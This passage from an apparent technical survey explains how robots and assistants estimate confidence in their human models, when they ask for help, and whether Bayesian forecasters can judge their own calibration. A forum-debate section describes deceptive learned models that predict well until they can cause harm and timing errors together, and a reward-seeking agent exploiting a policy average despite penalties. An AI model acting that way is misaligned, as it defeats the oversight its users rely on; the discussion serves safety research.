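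This last result is surprising because vague forecasts are supposed to keep the robot away. The 1% limit may explain it, though the experiment did not test this. If the walker were equally likely to be anywhere on the 3.66-metre-square floor, the probability of her being in any given 30-centimetre square would be only 0.7%, which is below the limit. Without a large enough tracking margin, a sufficiently vague forecast would therefore no longer restrict the robot at all.

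The comparison is also limited because the two fixed values of β differ by a factor of 200 and the researchers tested nothing in between. A constant β of 1 might have captured some of the benefit, so the results don't show how much of it came from adapting β and how much from avoiding extreme values.

### A robot arm that estimates both the objective and its confidence

The quadcopter only needs to avoid people, but a household robot learns from people what they want it to do. If its model of them is wrong, it can learn the wrong thing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the confidence parameter to this problem, using a seven-joint robot arm that carries a cup.

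The arm's hypothesis space is the set of possible objectives in its model. In the demonstration study, the model had three features of a movement: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. An objective is a vector of weights θ (theta) on these features that gives each movement a cost, the weighted sum of its features. The probability of a demonstration is proportional to exp(−β × cost), so a person who cares about distance from the laptop should usually demonstrate movements with a low cost under an objective that weights that feature. The robot considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and it updated the probabilities of all the combinations jointly by Bayes' rule. The weight vectors all had to have the same length (norm), because doubling the weights and halving β gives the same probabilities and would leave β without a fixed meaning.

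If some objective explains the demonstration well, the probability concentrates on that objective and a high β. If none does, the probability concentrates on low values of β and spreads over all the objectives, and the robot has detected that its model is misspecified. It can then stop and ask, or disregard the input. The second happens automatically as β approaches 0, because at β = 0 a demonstration is equally probable under every objective and so leaves the robot's beliefs about the objective unchanged.

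**Demonstrations.** Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to the table, and the researchers compared what they wanted with what the robot inferred.

| What the people were trying to do | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop, a known feature | the right objective with high confidence for 10 of the 12 |
| Keep the cup away from their bodies, an unknown feature | no clear objective and very low confidence |
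| The same, from a different starting position | for some, the laptop objective with high confidence; for others, very low confidence |
| Keep the cup close to the table, a known feature | no clear objective from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 together |

The arm reacted correctly in the first two cases. In the third, some people happened to steer clear of the laptop while protecting their clothes, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. In the last case the objective was in the hypothesis space, but the robot's formula favoured lowering the cup to table height at once. People lowered it gradually, so their ordinary movement looked like noise to the robot.

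**Corrections.** People can also push the arm while it is working. Here the robot has to decide quickly, so it estimates β separately from the effort behind the push:

estimated β = k / (2λ(effort of the push − least effort that would have had the same effect)),

where effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. The "effect" covers only the features that the robot knows. If the only one is height above the table, a push straight down wastes almost no effort and gives a high estimate. A twist that sets the cup upright may also lower the arm a little, but a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far, so the estimate is low.

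Another 12 people each pushed the arm to correct a particular feature. The researchers then estimated β several times from the same pushes, with different features removed from the robot's model. The estimate was significantly higher when the model contained the feature the person was correcting (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature's presence had no effect.

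They used these data to teach the arm how likely a correction is to concern a known feature, given its estimated β. The arm scales its learning by that probability, w:

new weights = old weights − α × w × (change in the features caused by the push),

where α sets the size of the learning step. Ordinary methods assume w = 1 and learn from every push in full.

In the final study, 12 participants corrected the arm in four tasks. They used one version of the robot that always learned in full from corrections and another that estimated β. The robot's model included the relevant feature in only two of the tasks. Regret measures how far the robot's final movement was from the intended one. The learning path is the total distance the weights moved, which is long if the robot keeps learning things and then unlearning them.

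| Feature that people corrected | Regret | Learning path |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the robot | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) |
| Unknown to the robot | lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β. (The paper reports F(1, 7) = 9.15 and p = 0.0046, but that F value with those degrees of freedom gives a p of about 0.02.) They did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a low β keeps the arm from learning the wrong thing but doesn't help it learn what the person wants.

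The arm also learned from labels that a robot in a home would lack. Bobu and colleagues had told people which feature to correct, so the researchers could label each push as explicable or not. The arm learned from those labels how low β had to be to count as suspicious. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't yet do this calibration automatically.

### Updating a safety guarantee as confidence changes

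A planner can also use the forward reachable tube, which is the set of all places another person or car could reach within the next few seconds. A robot that stays out of the tube is safe as long as the other party's actions stay within the range the tube assumes. Lower confidence should widen this range, but recomputing the tube normally takes too long to do on the road. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, compute the tubes for a family of ranges in advance.

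Their self-driving car repeats the following steps:

1. A neural network called Trajectron++ forecasts the steering and acceleration of a human driver over the next three seconds, as a bell curve with a mean and a variance.
2. A Bayes filter compares the driver's latest action with the forecast at β = 1, which leaves the curve as it is, and at β = 0.03, which makes its variance 33 times as large.
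3. The car averages the two values of β, weighted by their probabilities, and divides the variance by the result.
4. It takes a central section of the widened curve as the range of actions to guard against.
5. It looks up the tube for that range, adds a collision radius of 1.5 metres, and brakes if its own path would enter the enlarged area.

To make the lookup possible, Nakamura and Bansal add the limits of the range to the variables that describe the human-driven car, alongside its position and speed. The problem then has 14 dimensions, whereas traditional methods can typically handle about six. They therefore train a neural network, DeepReach, to solve it before the car sets out. Checking for a collision then takes 0.0037 seconds on average.

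The filter reacts strongly to surprising actions. For a single control such as steering, an action exactly at the mean multiplies the odds of full confidence by 5.8, while one four standard deviations away divides them by about 400. Nakamura and Bansal observed that the car takes longer to regain confidence if the lower value of β is higher. This is because the two curves are then more alike, so an action at the mean raises the odds less, multiplying them by only 1.8 when the lower value is 0.3.

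They tested the method on two scenes that are rare in the network's training data. In both, the self-driving car approaches a junction at 21 metres per second and needs at least 22 metres to stop.

| Scene | Distance from the stop line on detecting the danger, with β | The same, without β |
|---|---|---|
| Another driver makes a U-turn from the far right lane | 52.46 m | 10.49 m |
| Another driver runs a stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.83 m |

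The car stopped safely in both scenes with the confidence parameter and crashed in both without it. The method can therefore work, but two scenes are too few to show how often the car would brake for no reason. Nakamura and Bansal also chose the lower value of β by hand to perform well in these same scenes.

The word "guarantee" also needs qualifying, because the central section in step 4 contains only 7.5% of the probability for each control. Even at the lowest confidence, the range extends only about half of the original standard deviation to either side of the mean, and under the original forecast the driver would stay inside it about 41% of the time. The tube is more conservative than these figures suggest, because it allows for the driver holding an extreme action for the full three seconds, but it still excludes many actions that are plausible under the network's forecast.

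Computing speed has also limited the original method's use on robots that move among pedestrians. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) run the filter over β and a list of possible destinations on a graphics processor, simulating 8,192 possible futures in parallel. This produces about 125 forecasts a second for one person, 300 times as fast as a simple version on an ordinary processor. Earlier demonstrations had involved at most two people and a slow robot. Here a wheeled robot moved among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, at up to 1.1 metres per second in one experiment.

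In this crowd, the cautious forecasts for several people filled most of the free space and left the robot hardly anywhere to go. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by excluding fast movements from the forecasts for anyone standing still. They also report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. Faster computation lets the robot detect such a mismatch sooner but does not remove it.

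### What a low beta leaves open

The quadcopter's model assumes that the walker does not react to it. If she steps aside to let it pass, her detour has a low Q, so β falls and the quadcopter keeps further away from her. Fisac and colleagues argue that a cooperative person only makes the robot safer, and here the quadcopter does err on the side of caution. But Lu and colleagues often saw people adjust to their robot, and each adjustment enters the filter as evidence about the model. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) uses a Bayes filter to infer whether the person is concerned about the robot.

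The family of models also limits which departures a robot can notice. If someone is walking to an unknown door directly behind a known one, her steps fit the model and β stays high until she passes the known door. The people who avoided the laptop by accident while protecting their clothes misled the arm in the same way. Bobu and colleagues point out that a richer set of objectives makes this problem worse, because some objective will fit almost any single demonstration. Their remedy is more varied demonstrations, since a wrong objective is unlikely to explain all of them. An agent with a very flexible user model should therefore be careful about treating a good fit to a few examples as a sign that it understands the person.

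The robot can't tell why β is low. Suppose one walker tosses a coin before every step to decide whether to swerve, and another swerves on every second step to avoid evenly spaced puddles. Both swerve half the time, and a filter without forgetting arrives at β = 0 for both. For the first walker, 50% is the best possible forecast, but a model that included the puddles could be right almost every time about the second. The quadcopter can treat both walkers alike because it needs only the spread of the forecast to keep a safe distance, but a robot that has to decide whether to look for a better model needs to distinguish them. Similarly, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing objective from an error in the Boltzmann formula itself.

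*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) makes the diagnosis more specific by giving each feature its own β. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but carry it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot compares the variation in each feature with the variation in simulated movements where that feature did or did not matter. Unusually large variation suggests that the person was not controlling that feature.

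The robot still can't tell from the demonstrations whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. In the formula, each feature's β appears only multiplied by that feature's weight, so the product is zero if either of them is. The robot resolves this by telling her that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asking for new demonstrations with that in mind.

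In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the reward of the robot's behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and demonstrations given after watching the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016 (F(2, 22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). The effect is small but consistent. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested only whether people can use a correct diagnosis. The evidence that the robot can make a correct diagnosis comes from simulations.

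Giving new demonstrations is hard for someone who has struggled to give good ones. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot show two movements and ask which one the person prefers. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, discards what it inferred about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair of movements it expects to learn the most from, which will usually differ in a poorly taught feature. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing such questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. But both methods choose from a list of candidate features that someone has to supply, so the robot still can't ask about a feature missing from the list.

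## An imitator that asks when its leading models disagree

An average of several forecasts hides how far apart they are. If three equally weighted models give the calendar user a 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 chance of accepting an invitation, the combined forecast is 0.7. It is also 0.7 if they give 0.99, 0.99 and 0.12, but then at least one model is badly wrong, and a few answers from the user would show which.

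*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator, an agent that tries to choose each action with the same probability as a particular person, the demonstrator. The more the imitator's models disagree, the more often it asks the demonstrator what to do. Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed situations that restart, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. This imitator instead learns while it acts, without restarts. An assistant is in the same position, because it can't start again after offending a client in its user's name.

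### From weights to a query

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator and repeats four steps:

1. It updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule after each answer from the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the models by weight. A model is a top model if its weight is at least α (alpha) times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any top model gives.
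4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it makes a query and the demonstrator chooses.

Suppose the calendar assistant has four models and α is 0.1.

| Weight | Weight needed to be a top model | Probability of "accept" | Probability of "decline" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
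| 0.15 | 0.095 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The fourth model does not qualify. Among the other three, the lowest probability of "accept" is 0.6 and the lowest probability of "decline" is 0.2, so the assistant accepts with probability 0.6, declines with probability 0.2 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.2. When there are only two actions, the probability of asking equals the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities of "accept" among the qualifying models. At α = 0.01 the fourth model would also qualify, and the assistant would accept with probability 0.1, decline with probability 0.2 and ask with probability 0.7.

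Using the lowest probability is cautious. If the correct model is among the top models, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action on its own, so it never does anything unaided that she would never do. Queries can raise the overall probability slightly. Suppose the user declines 20% of invitations, and the assistant declines 20% on its own and passes another 20% to her. She declines 20% of those, so the overall chance of declining is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. In general, the overall probability of an action is at most the demonstrator's own probability multiplied by one plus the query probability.

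A weighted average does not give this protection. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a Bayesian average must leave some probability in unfamiliar situations for actions the demonstrator would never take, because the data do not yet rule them out. They show that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this probability even if its designers penalise it for straying from the average. They propose replacing the average with the minimum rule.

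The query probability measures disagreement between models, not how predictable the user is. If she tosses a coin for her Friday invitations and all the top models forecast 0.5, the imitator never asks her. It answers at random and is wrong half the time. That is acceptable if the goal is to reproduce a pattern of behaviour, but the calendar assistant has to give the answer she wants for each invitation, so it would still need to weigh the expected harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of a query.

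### How losses end the queries

Models with a higher logarithmic loss lose weight and eventually drop out of the top set. Suppose the user accepts 80% of her invitations, and three models with equal starting weights forecast 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The 0.6 model's average loss per answer is about 0.092 higher than the correct model's, and the 0.7 model's is about 0.026 higher. With α at 0.01 and a typical run of answers, the 0.6 model drops out after 48 queries, which lowers the query probability from 0.2 to 0.1. The 0.7 model drops out after 179 queries, and the assistant stops asking.

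The imitator takes about 1,550 invitations to make those 179 queries, because it updates its weights only when the demonstrator chooses, and so it learns more slowly as it asks less. The calendar assistant could learn faster, since its user also corrects its mistakes. The choice of α affects how long this takes and how safe the imitator is.

| α | Queries until only the correct model is left | Invitations by then | Guaranteed chance that the correct model never drops out |
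|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86 | about 770 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 179 | about 1,550 | 97% |
| 0.000001 | 537 | about 4,600 | 99.9997% |

This method depends on a proper loss. Under absolute error, the overconfident model B in the earlier example would displace the correct model from the top set at α = 0.01, and the assistant would stop asking and rely on the wrong model.

### What the theorems guarantee

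The main assumption behind the guarantees is realizability, which means that the demonstrator's true policy is on the imitator's list, with some starting weight w. The list can be infinite but must be countable. For example, Cohen and colleagues suggest listing every computer program that runs in linear time and giving shorter programs more weight. They assume nothing about how the environment behaves, and the demonstrator may act at random or change over time.

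They first show that the correct model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. On average, the inverse of the correct model's weight never rises, and a positive quantity with this property has a chance of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. The correct model leaves the top set only if its weight falls below α, which means the inverse grows from 1/w to more than 1/α, an increase by a factor of more than w/α. The chance of that is at most α/w, which is 3% for the three calendar models at α = 0.01.

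The query probability also falls towards zero. With A possible actions,

expected sum of (query probability)³ over all time ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum can be finite only if the query probabilities shrink, though the imitator may keep asking forever at a falling rate. For example, a query probability of 1/√t on invitation t would satisfy the theorem and mean about 200 queries in the first 10,000 invitations.

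As long as the correct model stays in the top set, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's in the same sense, with the same bound divided by 1 − α/w. Convergence and rare queries would each mean little alone, because an agent could achieve the first by always asking and the second by never asking.

Two further theorems about the consequences of the actions assume a fair setting, in which neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether a person or the imitator chose an action. In this setting, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the histories the imitator produces and those the demonstrator would produce grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the divergence per step tends to zero. If an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge.

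These bounds are far too loose to use for planning. For the three calendar models at α = 0.01, the query bound is 168 million, while the sum in the worked example is about 3. The bound on unlikely events is even weaker. Over 1,000 invitations, it is uninformative unless the event's probability under the user has roughly 24,000 zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues describe their proof as circuitous and do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

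### A simulated travel agency

In the paper's one small simulation, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four features each time, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The imitator knows these three options but not which one applies to each client and feature, so it has 3¹² = 531,441 models. A client quits when the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as well as the client's own, or as soon as a recommendation lacks a feature the client always wants.

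With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of about 487 queries per run over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps. About 12,300 of the steps in a run involved a request, so the imitator queried on about 4% of requests. No client quit. After 1,000 steps of one run, the top models' probabilities for a particular recommendation to the second client ranged from 0.11 to 0.44. The model with the most weight gave it 0.22, and the imitator used 0.11.

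If all the models started with equal weights, the theorem's bound for this simulation is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the algorithm can do much better than its guarantee. But the researchers did not compare the imitator with any other agent, and they included the true demonstrator in its list of models, so the simulation can't show how the imitator would handle a person whom none of its models describes.

### When the right model is missing

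Misspecification is more dangerous here than the falling query rate suggests, because an agent may stop asking after eliminating every model but one wrong one. Suppose the three calendar models forecast 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 as before, but the user accepts only 20% of her invitations. The 0.6 model has the lowest loss, and at α = 0.01 it is typically the only top model after about 24 queries, or some 200 invitations. The assistant then stops asking and accepts 60% of her invitations indefinitely.

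Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is infeasible in many practical settings, since no computational model will match a person exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator avoids a bad event if the best available model gives that event a low probability, but they leave the proof to others. α is also hard to choose. They advise setting it a few orders of magnitude below the correct model's starting weight, but the designer has to estimate that weight without knowing which model is correct.

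### Too many models to rule out

A long list of models makes realizability more plausible, but it also gives the correct model a smaller starting weight, so the assistant may need many queries. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 deterministic models, and each of the 999 wrong ones errs on a single, different invitation. On each of those invitations, one model disagrees with the rest. If α is low enough to keep every remaining model in the top set, the assistant asks 999 times, and each answer eliminates one model. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining models instead, ten would be enough.

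Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar case in 2021, when Cohen presented the work on a forum as *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that a learning process may select a model with its own aims, which predicts well until it has a chance to do harm. Such models might well err rarely and at different times. Christiano concluded that the number of queries could grow in proportion to 1/w, and that w would be astronomically small for a realistic list.

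In response, the paper proposes starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every choice. Most wrong models should fail quickly, so the correct model's weight should be much higher by the time the imitator starts to act. Cohen added on the forum that models with aims of their own would gain nothing individually from spreading out their errors, and might well err at the same important moments. Christiano objected that the theorem contributes little if the practical case depends on such arguments, and Cohen agreed that these arguments would be hard to formalise. The exchange does not rule out the worst case, and how common it would be is an open question.

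Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a modified rule for a demonstrator who never acts at random. It assumes that the correct model has a starting weight of at least δ and that all the harmful models together have at most ε. The agent acts when one side outweighs the other by more than ε, and otherwise asks. The number of queries is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001, that is a few dozen at most, leaving constants aside, instead of up to 1,000. The rule can therefore keep queries low even when the correct model starts out unlikely, as long as it is not too unlikely relative to the harmful ones. Christiano gave significant probability to the ratio ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make this rule impractical as well.

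In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe on every step. It should eventually do nearly as well as its mentor while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

### Approximating the posterior

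No computer can update the weights of every linear-time program. Training a neural network doesn't normally produce a ranked list of alternatives either, because gradient descent adjusts a single network step by step to reduce its loss. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", argued on the forum that getting anything like a set of top models from this process would be hard.

Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger answered that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they may share a mistake. This matters for the minimum rule because a model that gives a harmful action a low probability protects the user only if it is in the set. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later conceded that the imitator is intractable without approximation and that nobody yet has the tools to test it on language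 models.

### Asking when several options remain

Some robots already use a different rule that needs only one model. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system in which a language model proposes next steps for a robot and gives each one a confidence score. KnowNo keeps the options with high enough scores. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

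Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the cut-off. Suppose the calendar assistant has 99 past invitations with known answers and wants the right answer to be among its options at least 90% of the time. It subtracts its confidence in each right answer from one and sorts the results from lowest to highest. If the 90th is 0.65, it keeps every answer with a confidence of at least 0.35. When its confidence in "accept" is 0.9, only "accept" remains, so it accepts. When that confidence is 0.6, both answers remain, so it asks. This method keeps the right answer at least 90% of the time because a new invitation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list.

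This guarantee concerns coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer, and does not require calibrated probabilities. Squaring every confidence score would change the cut-off but leave every set the same, so the method neither rewards nor penalises that kind of exaggeration. If a user accepts 70% of her invitations unpredictably, the agent will query her every time, whether its model always forecasts 0.7 or always forecasts 0.99.

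The accuracy of the model's scores affects how often the system asks for help. Ren and colleagues note that the prediction sets are smallest on average when the scores equal the true probabilities, and that training with a proper scoring rule may bring language models' scores close to those probabilities. In their kitchen experiments, both PaLM-2L and the less suitable GPT-3.5 produced correct plans 87% of the time, against a target of 85%. The system asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

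KnowNo requires new situations to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, and people to answer queries faithfully. Its guarantee is also an average, so 90% coverage could mean 100% on four-fifths of the invitations and 50% on the rest. The imitator allows circumstances to change but assumes that one of its models is right, an assumption KnowNo doesn't need.

A robot can need a lot of help to reach high coverage. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to produce sets with several options less often. At a coverage target of 95%, the robot asked for help on 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training and 100% before any training. With the same model, the robot asked on 1% of steps at a target of 85% and on 13.3% at 96%. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal sets to the movements of a robot searching for an object in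 an unfamiliar building.

The robot arm in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) asks a question in words if several options remain, and asks a person to guide it physically if the only option left is "none of the above". People had to intervene on about 6% of steps when it moved a cup and 5% when it inserted a block, compared with 16% and 26% for EnsembleDAgger, a method that asks when several trained controllers disagree. Yuan and colleagues explain that controllers may disagree about how to grasp a cup even when either way would work. The minimum rule would also ask about such differences, because it compares the probabilities of actions regardless of whether the choice between them matters.

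## Testing whether an agent's estimate of its own error is right

An assistant that accepts invitations without asking relies on its own estimate of how often it will be wrong, and that estimate can be badly off. The exaggerating assistant in the first section expected a squared error of 0.08, but its actual squared error was 0.24, and nothing in its forecasts revealed the difference. A theorem from 1982 shows that even an ideal Bayesian reasoner would not notice such a mistake by examining its own beliefs.

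### Why a Bayesian forecaster is certain of its calibration

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who each day gives a probability for an event on the next day, such as rain, and then learns the outcome. The forecaster is coherent, meaning his probabilities obey the laws of probability. He starts with one probability distribution over everything he might observe and computes each forecast by conditioning that distribution on the record so far. A calendar assistant fits this description if it computes its forecasts by Bayes' rule from a fixed list of models.

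To test him, someone picks out some of the days by a rule. Any rule will do, as long as it includes or excludes each day before the outcome is known. For the assistant, a rule might pick the invitations with forecasts between 0.68 and 0.72, all the evening invitations, or every invitation that follows a refusal. Dawid proved that if the rule keeps picking cases forever, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the following:

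(share of the picked events that happen) − (average forecast for them) → 0.

With the rule that picks forecasts near 0.7, this amounts to certainty that about 70% of those events will happen.

The proof follows the forecaster's surprises, where a surprise is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. By his own probabilities, each surprise averages zero given all that he knew when he made the forecast. The rule can't change this average, because it uses only the same knowledge. Now divide the surprise on the nth picked day by n and keep a running total. The total has no expected drift, and its variance is at most

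1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41,

since a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4. A total with no drift and a bounded variance settles at some finite value with probability 1. By a standard result called Kronecker's lemma, the plain average of the surprises must then tend to zero, and this average is the gap between frequency and forecast.

Every probability in this argument is the forecaster's own, so a bad model assigns probability 1 to its own long-run calibration, just as a good one does. A model that forecasts 0.99 for every invitation, whatever the user has done so far, assigns probability 1 to her accepting 99% of them in the long run. The statistician Joseph Kadane similarly pointed out, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one is coherent.

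The theorem also makes it incoherent for a Bayesian assistant to recalibrate its forecasts. Suppose the assistant has forecast 0.7 for each of 100 invitations and the user has accepted only 50. By the assistant's own probabilities, the chance of 50 or fewer acceptances was about 1 in 45,000. Even so, the assistant can't coherently treat its next forecast of 0.7 as 0.5, because it already used the whole record to compute that forecast. Bayes' rule would have produced 0.5 if the record had justified it.

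The robots that adjust a confidence parameter, β, are also certain about their forecast, which averages over the several values of β already in their starting distribution. This certainty is mistaken for the walker who swerves on 70% of her steps, because the robot's forecast of a swerve never exceeds 50%.

Dawid also describes when the certainty is justified. Under weak conditions, the forecaster's predictions will become calibrated if his models include the true one and he has not ruled it out in advance. Poor calibration therefore discredits the whole list of models. A simple check can fail to reveal that the true model is missing, though. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who assumes that all outcomes are independent and have the same unknown probability. An assistant that made this assumption would forecast (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r acceptances in n invitations.

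Suppose the user's answers come in streaks. She accepts 85% of the invitations that follow an acceptance and 35% of those that follow a refusal, which makes 70% overall. The assistant's forecast settles at 0.7, which matches her overall rate. But a test limited to invitations that follow a refusal compares the same 0.7 with an acceptance rate of 35%.

### Is the certainty immodest?

The theorem troubled Dawid himself. He favoured a version of Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving zero probability to anything that could happen. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster gives zero probability to being miscalibrated himself. Dawid concluded that coherence might not be a universal standard. He proposed that a forecaster treat his own distribution as doctors would treat a statistical program for diagnosis, using it while it works and changing or discarding it when it doesn't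 match the record. He admitted that this procedure is incoherent and might not improve the forecasts.

Kadane was less worried. He pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite one, and that someone who has truly decided in advance how to respond to every possible record has no reason to change the plan. In practice nobody can make such a plan, because they would have to anticipate every future discovery in meteorology. The assistant is in an easier position than Dawid's forecaster, because its designers never thought it infallible and can replace its models.

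In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot turned Dawid's worry into an objection to Bayesianism as an account of rationality. He argues that Bayesians must be certain of long-run success even at tasks where they know that failure is typical ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). In his main example, an agent sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the string is periodic. If no finite amount of data can settle the agent's opinion for good, then for typical strings it keeps changing its mind forever, even though it gives this outcome zero probability.

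Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, applies the argument to calibration. He sets a low standard that only requires the average surprise to tend to zero on the days with forecasts of at least 0.5 and, separately, on the remaining days. He then imagines two players who write an endless weather record by taking turns, each adding as many days as they like. The second player wants the forecaster to fail, so she makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise. The surprise on each of her days is at least 0.5 in size, so if she adds enough days, the average surprise in one of the two groups reaches 0.25 in size, and she ends her turn. The first player can undo this, but the second player does it again on every turn, so the averages never both settle at zero.

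Topologists call a set of records meagre, and treat it as negligibly small, if the second player can always keep the finished record out of it. The records on which any given forecaster is calibrated therefore form a meagre set, yet a Bayesian forecaster is certain that the finished record will be one of them.

Belot considers the reply that a sensible agent may ignore the failures, as people ignore the possibility that all their experience is a dream. He answers that the failures are ordinary possibilities, which differ from the rest only in what the agent will observe. Another reply is to forbid agents from staying open-minded forever about questions such as periodicity. Belot finds this strange, since a scientist might reasonably suspect that a system is chaotic without being sure. The calibration result also applies to closed-minded agents, so forbidding open-mindedness would not avoid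 it.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reject the topological standard as self-defeating, because it requires extreme opinions in advance about matters such as long-run frequencies. In Belot's game, for example, a player who can write as many days as she likes can push the share of snowy days close to 0, then close to 1, and so on forever, so the typical record has no long-run frequency. An assistant guided by this kind of typicality would expect its user's overall acceptance rate to swing between almost 0% and almost 100% forever. Cisewski and colleagues propose a different standard of modesty, under which people with rival opinions should let new facts resolve their disputes.

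Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) replies that the argument has no force against Bayesians who give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, even extreme humility can be coherent. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the probabilities this requires are deceptive in a technical sense, so calling them modest is at least problematic. *Pride and Probability* finds that Bayesian success is topologically typical in several classes of problems, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it is not. *The calibration question* (1984) objects to the standard itself, arguing that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event.

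An agent can decide whether to rely on its user model without settling this dispute. Even if the certainty is rational, it comes with every coherent model, so it can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. Under a strictly proper loss, every forecast also has a lower expected loss than its rivals when the expectation is calculated from that forecast, so this comparison can't distinguish good models from bad ones either.

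### Calibration without knowledge of the subject

Actual calibration might seem to be better evidence than a belief in it. Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent forecaster could use its record so well that it would be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out in a single page. Imagine that nature reads each forecast a and makes rain happen with probability

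a + 1/2 if a is at most 1/2, and 1 − a if it is higher.

The result never equals a. It rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.7 and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3. For any deterministic forecaster, there is a sequence of outcomes that does this, because the past record determines the next forecast.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated against an adversary who controls the weather by choosing forecasts partly at random. As Belot notes, randomness doesn't help if the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the weather. It helps if the adversary knows only the probability that the forecaster will choose each forecast.

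One way to test this is to divide the probabilities into ten ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and have the assistant always announce the midpoint of one of them. For each range, the assistant records how many invitations the user accepts. If it has announced 65% 20 times, she should have accepted between 12 and 14 of those invitations. If she accepted 17, the error is 3 on the high side.

For each new invitation, the assistant looks for a range with no error and announces its midpoint. The lowest range can't have too few acceptances and the highest can't have too many, so if every range has an error, some range with too many acceptances must be directly below one with too few. The assistant then picks randomly between the midpoints of those two ranges, with probabilities in inverse proportion to their errors. If the 60–70% range has 3 acceptances too many and the 70–80% range has 1 too few,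 it announces 0.65 with probability 1/4 and 0.75 with probability 3/4.

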